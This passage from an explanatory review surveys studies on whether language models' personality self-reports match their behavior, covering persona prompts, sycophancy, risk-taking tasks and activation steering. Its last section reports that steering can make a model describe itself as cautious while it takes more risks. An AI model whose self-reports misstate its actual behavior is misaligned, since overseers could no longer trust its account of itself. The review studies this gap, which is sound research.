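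Some of the stability figures are also surprisingly extreme. For Qwen3 235B, sycophancy in the two arrangements correlated at −.96. In separate sessions the model never saw the questionnaire before the task, so those runs differed only in temperature, system prompt and random seed, which hardly seems enough to produce such a figure. The scoring may have contributed, because the researchers adjusted the sign of the behavior scores according to the policy in the questionnaire in order to compare opposite policies. If they did this before calculating stability, the scores would fall into two groups, and the difference between the groups could push the correlation toward 1 or −1. The .98 for stereotyping might then overstate how reproducible that behavior is.

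Only two of the 11 models remained coherent overall in separate sessions, and persona prompts did not restore coherence in any of the others. Claude Haiku 4.5's coherence fell slightly, from .75 to .65, while Llama 3.3 70B's rose from .38 to .66. Priming cannot explain that rise, because the model did better without its earlier answers. These two models' self-reports may be useful on some subjects, but nobody could have identified the two without testing their behavior.

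Kocielnik and colleagues also say that differences between models' self-reports correlate with differences in their behavior, which would make questionnaires useful for choosing a model. Contreras's results, from more than twice as many models, suggest otherwise. The two studies used different questionnaires and measured different behaviors, so a narrow questionnaire might still rank models correctly on the one task it describes.

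The objection was therefore right that the Big Five was a poor choice for predicting these behaviors. But questions that matched the task more closely gave good predictions mainly when the model's own answers were in its context.

### Scoring the responses

Other researchers skip the questionnaire and score what models do. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations with users of different backgrounds. They used 809 measures, each for an observable behavior classed as beneficial or harmful. An AI judge decided whether the behavior occurred.

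The models showed the desirable behaviors in 68.7 percent of evaluations but avoided the undesirable ones in only 53.1 percent. They did worst at supporting users' own learning. The best and worst models differed by 38.6 percentage points in avoiding harmful behavior and by 15.9 points in showing beneficial behavior. A personality questionnaire would need to predict these differences, which are large enough to matter to anyone choosing between models.

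Contreras's warning about AI judges applies here too, though less strongly, because deciding whether a reply contains a defined behavior leaves less to interpretation than rating its "responsiveness". Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also had experts review a share of the judge's decisions, and a majority of the experts agreed with the judge in 83.3 percent of those cases. If both verdicts were equally common, guessing would produce 50 percent agreement, and the judge's score would be two-thirds of the way from there to perfect agreement.

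Direct scoring does not produce a fixed character profile either. The models' rankings changed with the benchmark, the user's age group and the weight given to each measure. The users were also simulated, so the scores may not fully apply to conversations with real people.

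## Changing the described personality, September 2025 to October 2026

Self-reports varied little in the 2025 study's main test. Experimenters can create more variation by telling a model to be agreeable, or by altering its internal activity, and then check whether its self-report and its behavior both change. This is also closer to how developers use personality, since a company that wants a patient tutor will usually write a persona prompt describing one.

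### Three trait words

In their third experiment, Han and colleagues gave persona prompts to the same twelve instruction-tuned models. Some prompts described an agreeable character, which should have made the models more sycophantic. Others described a character with strong self-regulation, which should have made them turn over fewer cards in the card task. Each prompt contained three trait words in one of three styles from earlier research:

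- a plain statement, such as "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate";
- a request to respond in a way that matches a first-person description beginning "I'm agreeable";
- an order to adopt an identity and answer "in strict accordance" with it.

The analysis ran backwards from what a reader might expect. Instead of estimating how much the persona changed a score, the researchers estimated how well the score revealed whether the model had received the persona prompt:

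log-odds of the persona prompt = a + b × score.

Scores are in standard deviations. If b is 0, the score doesn't help predict whether the model had the persona prompt. If b is 4, each extra standard deviation multiplies the odds that it did by about 55.

Across the three prompting styles, b was 3.6 to 4.4 for reported agreeableness and 2.2 to 2.9 for reported self-regulation. It was −0.05 to 0.32 for sycophantic behavior and −0.14 to 0.20 for risk-taking behavior. None of the risk-taking results was significant, but one style had a significant effect on sycophancy, so Han and colleagues describe the effect on behavior as "little or inconsistent" rather than zero.

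These coefficients show how detectable the persona is, which depends on the spread of the scores as well as the size of the change. Suppose a model always rates its agreeableness between 4.2 and 4.3 by default and between 4.5 and 4.6 with the persona. The rating is enough to identify the prompt every time, although it rises by only 0.3 points. If the model's sycophancy rose from 30 to 40 percent but varied widely between runs, it would be a poor way to identify the prompt, yet users would be more likely to notice the change.

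The contrast between 4 and almost 0 therefore makes the gap look larger than it is. For a single score, a coefficient as small as 0.32 means a shift of at most about a third of a standard deviation. The typical human correlation of .20 would predict roughly that shift if the persona had raised agreeableness by one and a half standard deviations. The most effective style may have come close to the effect expected in humans, but the other two did not.

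The wording of the prompts also made it easier to change the questionnaire answers than the behavior in the tasks. A model told that it is "cooperative" can agree that it likes to cooperate without having a personality. The self-regulation prompts, with words such as "disciplined" and "organized", were even easier to detect from reported conscientiousness (4.2 to 4.8) than from reported self-regulation. The prompts give little guidance in the tasks. A compassionate character might defer to the user about a moral dilemma or might stand up for the person who would be harmed. The card task tells the model to maximize its points, so a goal-oriented character has no reason to turn over fewer cards than the best number.

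### Fuller characters

In their 2026 work on task-specific questionnaires, Kocielnik and colleagues used fuller character descriptions than three adjectives. They selected 30 descriptions that differed in demographics, occupation and personality, and gave each to the 11 models in both the questionnaire and the task, in separate sessions. If a model took on the character, the shared description should have made its answers and actions agree.

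The characters made self-reports steadier, and ratings from the two sessions matched better than before in 75 percent of model-task combinations. But the characters did not restore the coherence that most models had lost, and they weakened it in the two models that had kept it. The correlation between self-report and behavior rose from −.07 to .09 for sycophancy, barely distinguishable from no change, and fell from .53 to .38 for honesty.

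This test was limited because the characters made self-reports more varied in only half of the combinations. In the other half, there was no added variation that behavior could match. A nurse and an accountant may also have no particular reason to respond differently to a user's moral opinion.

In *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) matched the behavior to the trait more carefully. They wrote short decision scenarios for narrow parts of the Big Five, such as sociability and organization, and kept the 11 in which people's decisions correlated with their self-reports. The model being tested first gave a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points it would allocate, and then explained its choice in about 50 words. Another model, GPT-5.4, scored the number and explanation together on the trait.

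The researchers told 14 models to be high (a score of 4 on the five-point scale) or low (a score of 2) on each trait. In 12 of the models, self-reports came closer to the target than decisions did. DeepSeek V4 Pro's self-reports missed by 0.12 points on average and its decisions by 0.55. The difference was negligible in other models, such as GPT-4o (0.48 against 0.49).

However, these figures also show that the personas changed the decisions. A model that ignored the persona would miss the two targets by at least one point on average, because any fixed score between 2 and 4 is on average exactly one point away from them. Across the 14 models, decisions missed by about 0.6 on average, so they must have moved a good part of the way toward the targets. Some of that movement may be in the written explanations, where a model can describe itself in character much as it does on a questionnaire.

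Yang and colleagues also narrowed the gap by having the model, before each decision, state its assigned traits, say which of them the situation involved and plan how to act consistently with them. This reduced the average squared difference between self-report and decision scores by 21 percent, with improvement in 12 of 13 models. In a comparison on seven models, reminding the model of its persona achieved about four-fifths as much, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning did not help on average. Part of the problem may be that models do not apply the persona unless the prompt brings it up when they make a decision.

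### Prompts that do change behavior

In the same month as the Han study, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) reported much larger effects in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*. Their prompts opened with the same sentence as one of Han and colleagues' three prompt styles, asking the model to respond in a way that matched a description, but their description was far more forceful. For low conscientiousness, it listed ten adjectives, including "irresponsible", "lazy" and "careless", each preceded by "extremely".

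Self-reports moved to the ends of the scale as intended, and performance on tests of truthfulness, ethics and other safety-related matters also changed. The low-conscientiousness prompt lowered the safety test scores of GPT-4.1, Llama 3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick by 20 to 40 percentage points.

A model told to be extremely careless may take this as an instruction to answer badly. That would explain why the same prompt also substantially lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. It does not explain the results of another prompt, which combined low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism. With that prompt, GPT-4.1's score on everyday moral judgments fell by 26 points and Llama 3 70B's by 22, while both lost less than 3 points on MMLU. Both models could still answer general knowledge questions correctly but gave worse moral judgments in character.

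The effects were larger in one direction than the other. Raising conscientiousness improved scores on duty-based ethics by only 3.5 points in GPT-4.1 and 6.9 in Llama 3 70B. Han and colleagues tested only the upward direction, on models that already tend to describe themselves as agreeable and self-controlled. They might have found larger effects if they had asked for disagreeable and impulsive characters. However, Fitz and colleagues used only one prompt format and warn that small changes in wording could alter the results considerably.

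Extreme adjectives are not necessary, though. In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) simulated a hospital department in which seven AI agents discussed 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck. They kept the agents' reports on each patient the same and changed only the prompts for the deputy and the head of department, who made the decision. One version gave the head rules of conduct, such as to decide quickly. The other described only traits and motives, without mentioning treatment, tests or the patient's family.

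With no persona, the head chose to operate immediately in 57 percent of runs. Describing the head's traits as autocratic raised this to 77.5 percent, and describing them as anxious and avoidant lowered it to 15 percent. The rules changed the rate more, to 93 and 2 percent, so the traits alone produced 57 percent of the rules' effect for the autocratic head and 76 percent for the avoidant one. All the heads described by traits still planned surgery eventually, so the traits changed its timing.

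Other parts of the descriptions had no effect. The autocratic head's prompt described someone "inclined to stop weighing further evidence" after forming a view, but this head did not leave more warning signs unaddressed than the head without a persona. The avoidant head ordered more tests but rarely passed the decision to the family, although its prompt described someone who likes to spread responsibility. Bai and colleagues note that each missing behavior would break a norm of clinical practice, and suggest that the models' training may have suppressed them. They did not compare the decisions with self-reports, but a questionnaire score for "autocratic" could not have shown which parts of the description would affect the decisions.

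### Why the results differ

The effect of a described personality depends partly on whether the description points to an action the task offers. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) built three investigation games with the same structure but different stories: a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a jewel theft. In each game, a model could read documents, talk to characters, run tests or move around. Three models played with ten personas each, for 1,890 sessions in all.

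Personas affected behavior in every game. With Llama 3.1 70B in the disease game, success rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent depending on the persona. But the game's story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in how often models read, talked and tested as the persona did. Software trained to recognize the ten personas from behavior in one game identified them in another 10.4 percent of the time, about as often as guessing would (10 percent).

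The personas that did carry over contained words that matched an available action. A character who "prefers learning through conversation" talked more in all three games, while one inclined toward "high-level thinking" had no consistent style. When Wang and colleagues rewrote a persona to remove its action words but keep its psychological content, its consistency across games fell by 95 percent.

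This fits the other results fairly well. A head of department who fears complaints can obviously order more tests and wait, but being "compassionate" doesn't suggest changing a yes to a no as clearly. A persona may therefore have a strong effect in one task and none in another, so the positive and negative findings can both be right.

Stronger wording may also matter, but the persona studies differ in too many other ways to isolate its effect. Fitz and colleagues used more adjectives than Han and colleagues and made them more extreme, but they also often pushed models toward undesirable traits and scored answers to questions that mostly have a correct answer.

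### From behavior to self-report

All of these experiments start with a description and look for its effect on behavior. Starting with a behavior and looking for its effect on self-description can work better. Earlier in 2025, Betley and colleagues showed in *Tell me about yourself* that models trained into a behavior could then describe it, although their training included no self-descriptions (as recounted in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025).

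Bozoukov and colleagues repeated the experiment with a Google model, Gemma 2 9B. They trained it to prefer gambles, such as a 50 percent chance of a large reward over a smaller but certain one. Then they asked it questions such as whether it preferred risk or safety, and how it would rate its appetite for risk from 0 to 100. Every answer they tested matched the behavior. A model trained to write insecure code described its code as insecure in 85 percent of answers.

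Adjusting just one layer of the network was enough to produce the effect, and adding one fixed pattern to the model's internal activity reproduced nearly all of it. But the self-knowledge did not generalize. The pattern for risky choices led a model to call its code insecure only about 20 percent of the time, and the pattern for insecure code produced risk-seeking answers about 10 percent of the time.

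A model could produce these results without observing its own behavior. Training that makes risky options more attractive in general would change both which gamble the model picks and how it answers "risk or safety?". The self-report would still be accurate, which is what matters for predicting behavior. The questions also asked about risk after training on risk, so they resembled the task-specific questionnaires more than a Big Five inventory.

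### Changing the model's internal activity

A persona prompt may affect a questionnaire and a task differently simply because the model reads it alongside different text. To make the same change in both, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, used activation steering. As a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers collect these while the model reads two contrasting sets of text and subtract one average from the other:

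direction = average activation for risk-seeking text − average activation for cautious text.

Adding a multiple of this direction to the activations makes the model's output more like the first kind of text, and subtracting it makes the output more like the second.

The October 2026 study applied the method to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Ministral families. The researchers measured behavior with the card task and a similar task in which each pump of a balloon earns more but may burst it. They measured self-reports with the BFI, scored for a risk-taking profile, and a questionnaire with direct questions about willingness to take risks.

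The researchers made directions from four kinds of material and measured the difference in results between adding and subtracting each one. As a control, they did the same with random directions. The table expresses each effect in standard deviations of the random results, and an effect had to exceed about 3.5 to count as larger than the control. Each behavioral test covers one method of making a direction, one model and one task.

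| Source of the direction | Behavioral tests that beat the control | Median effect on behavior | Median effect on self-report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0 of 24 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0 of 16 | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| The model's own choices in the task | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in the task | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 6.9 (BFI), 33.4 (risk questionnaire) |

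Directions derived from trait descriptions (the first two rows) beat the control in 31 of 40 self-report tests but in none of the 40 behavioral tests. Insufficient strength does not explain the failure, at least here, because these directions still had no reliable effect on behavior when Kocielnik and colleagues applied them at eight times the standard strength.

Directions derived from the model's own choices changed its behavior but not its self-reports. This is harder to reconcile with the training experiments, where learning to take risks did change self-reports. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that training can strengthen a link that is otherwise weak. Another possible explanation is the way they built the directions. In the card task, they contrasted boards on which the model would turn over many cards with boards on which it would turn over few. Even a cautious person turns over more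 cards when fewer of them are losing cards, so the direction may represent a favorable board more than an appetite for risk. A favorable board has no bearing on a questionnaire. Consistent with this explanation, the directions kept only 7 percent of their effect when the researchers applied them to the other task.

Task instructions seemed to affect both self-report and behavior, but much of their effect on behavior came from words about quantity, as in "Flip as many cards as possible". When the researchers removed the parts of the direction that matched such cues, only 32 percent of the behavioral effect remained, too little to exceed the control. This correction may be too strict, because taking more risk in the card task means choosing a larger number.

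Finally, the researchers mixed a direction that affects behavior, B, with one that affects self-report, S:

combined direction = (1 − β) × B ± β × S,

where β sets the share of S. With a plus sign, self-reported and actual risk-taking moved the same way in 91 percent of cases. With a minus sign, they moved in opposite ways in 69 to 89 percent of cases, depending on the model. Someone with access to a model's activations could therefore make it describe itself as more cautious while it took more risks.

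The 91 percent does not show that self-report and behavior have a common source, because adding B and S would change both even if B changed only what the model does and S only what it says. The high success rate with the minus sign is more informative, because a strong link between self-report and behavior would have made it hard to push them in opposite directions. The Qwen model showed no such resistance, and the Ministral model showed the most.

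Steering requires access to a model's activations, which developers of the leading closed models do not give outsiders, so the result covers only four fairly small open-weight models. It also covers only risk-taking, measured from single decisions in two games. The card task had proved insensitive to persona prompts in 2025, while the simulated surgeons' timing responded strongly to trait descriptions. Steering directions built from trait descriptions might have more effect on decisions like the surgeons'.
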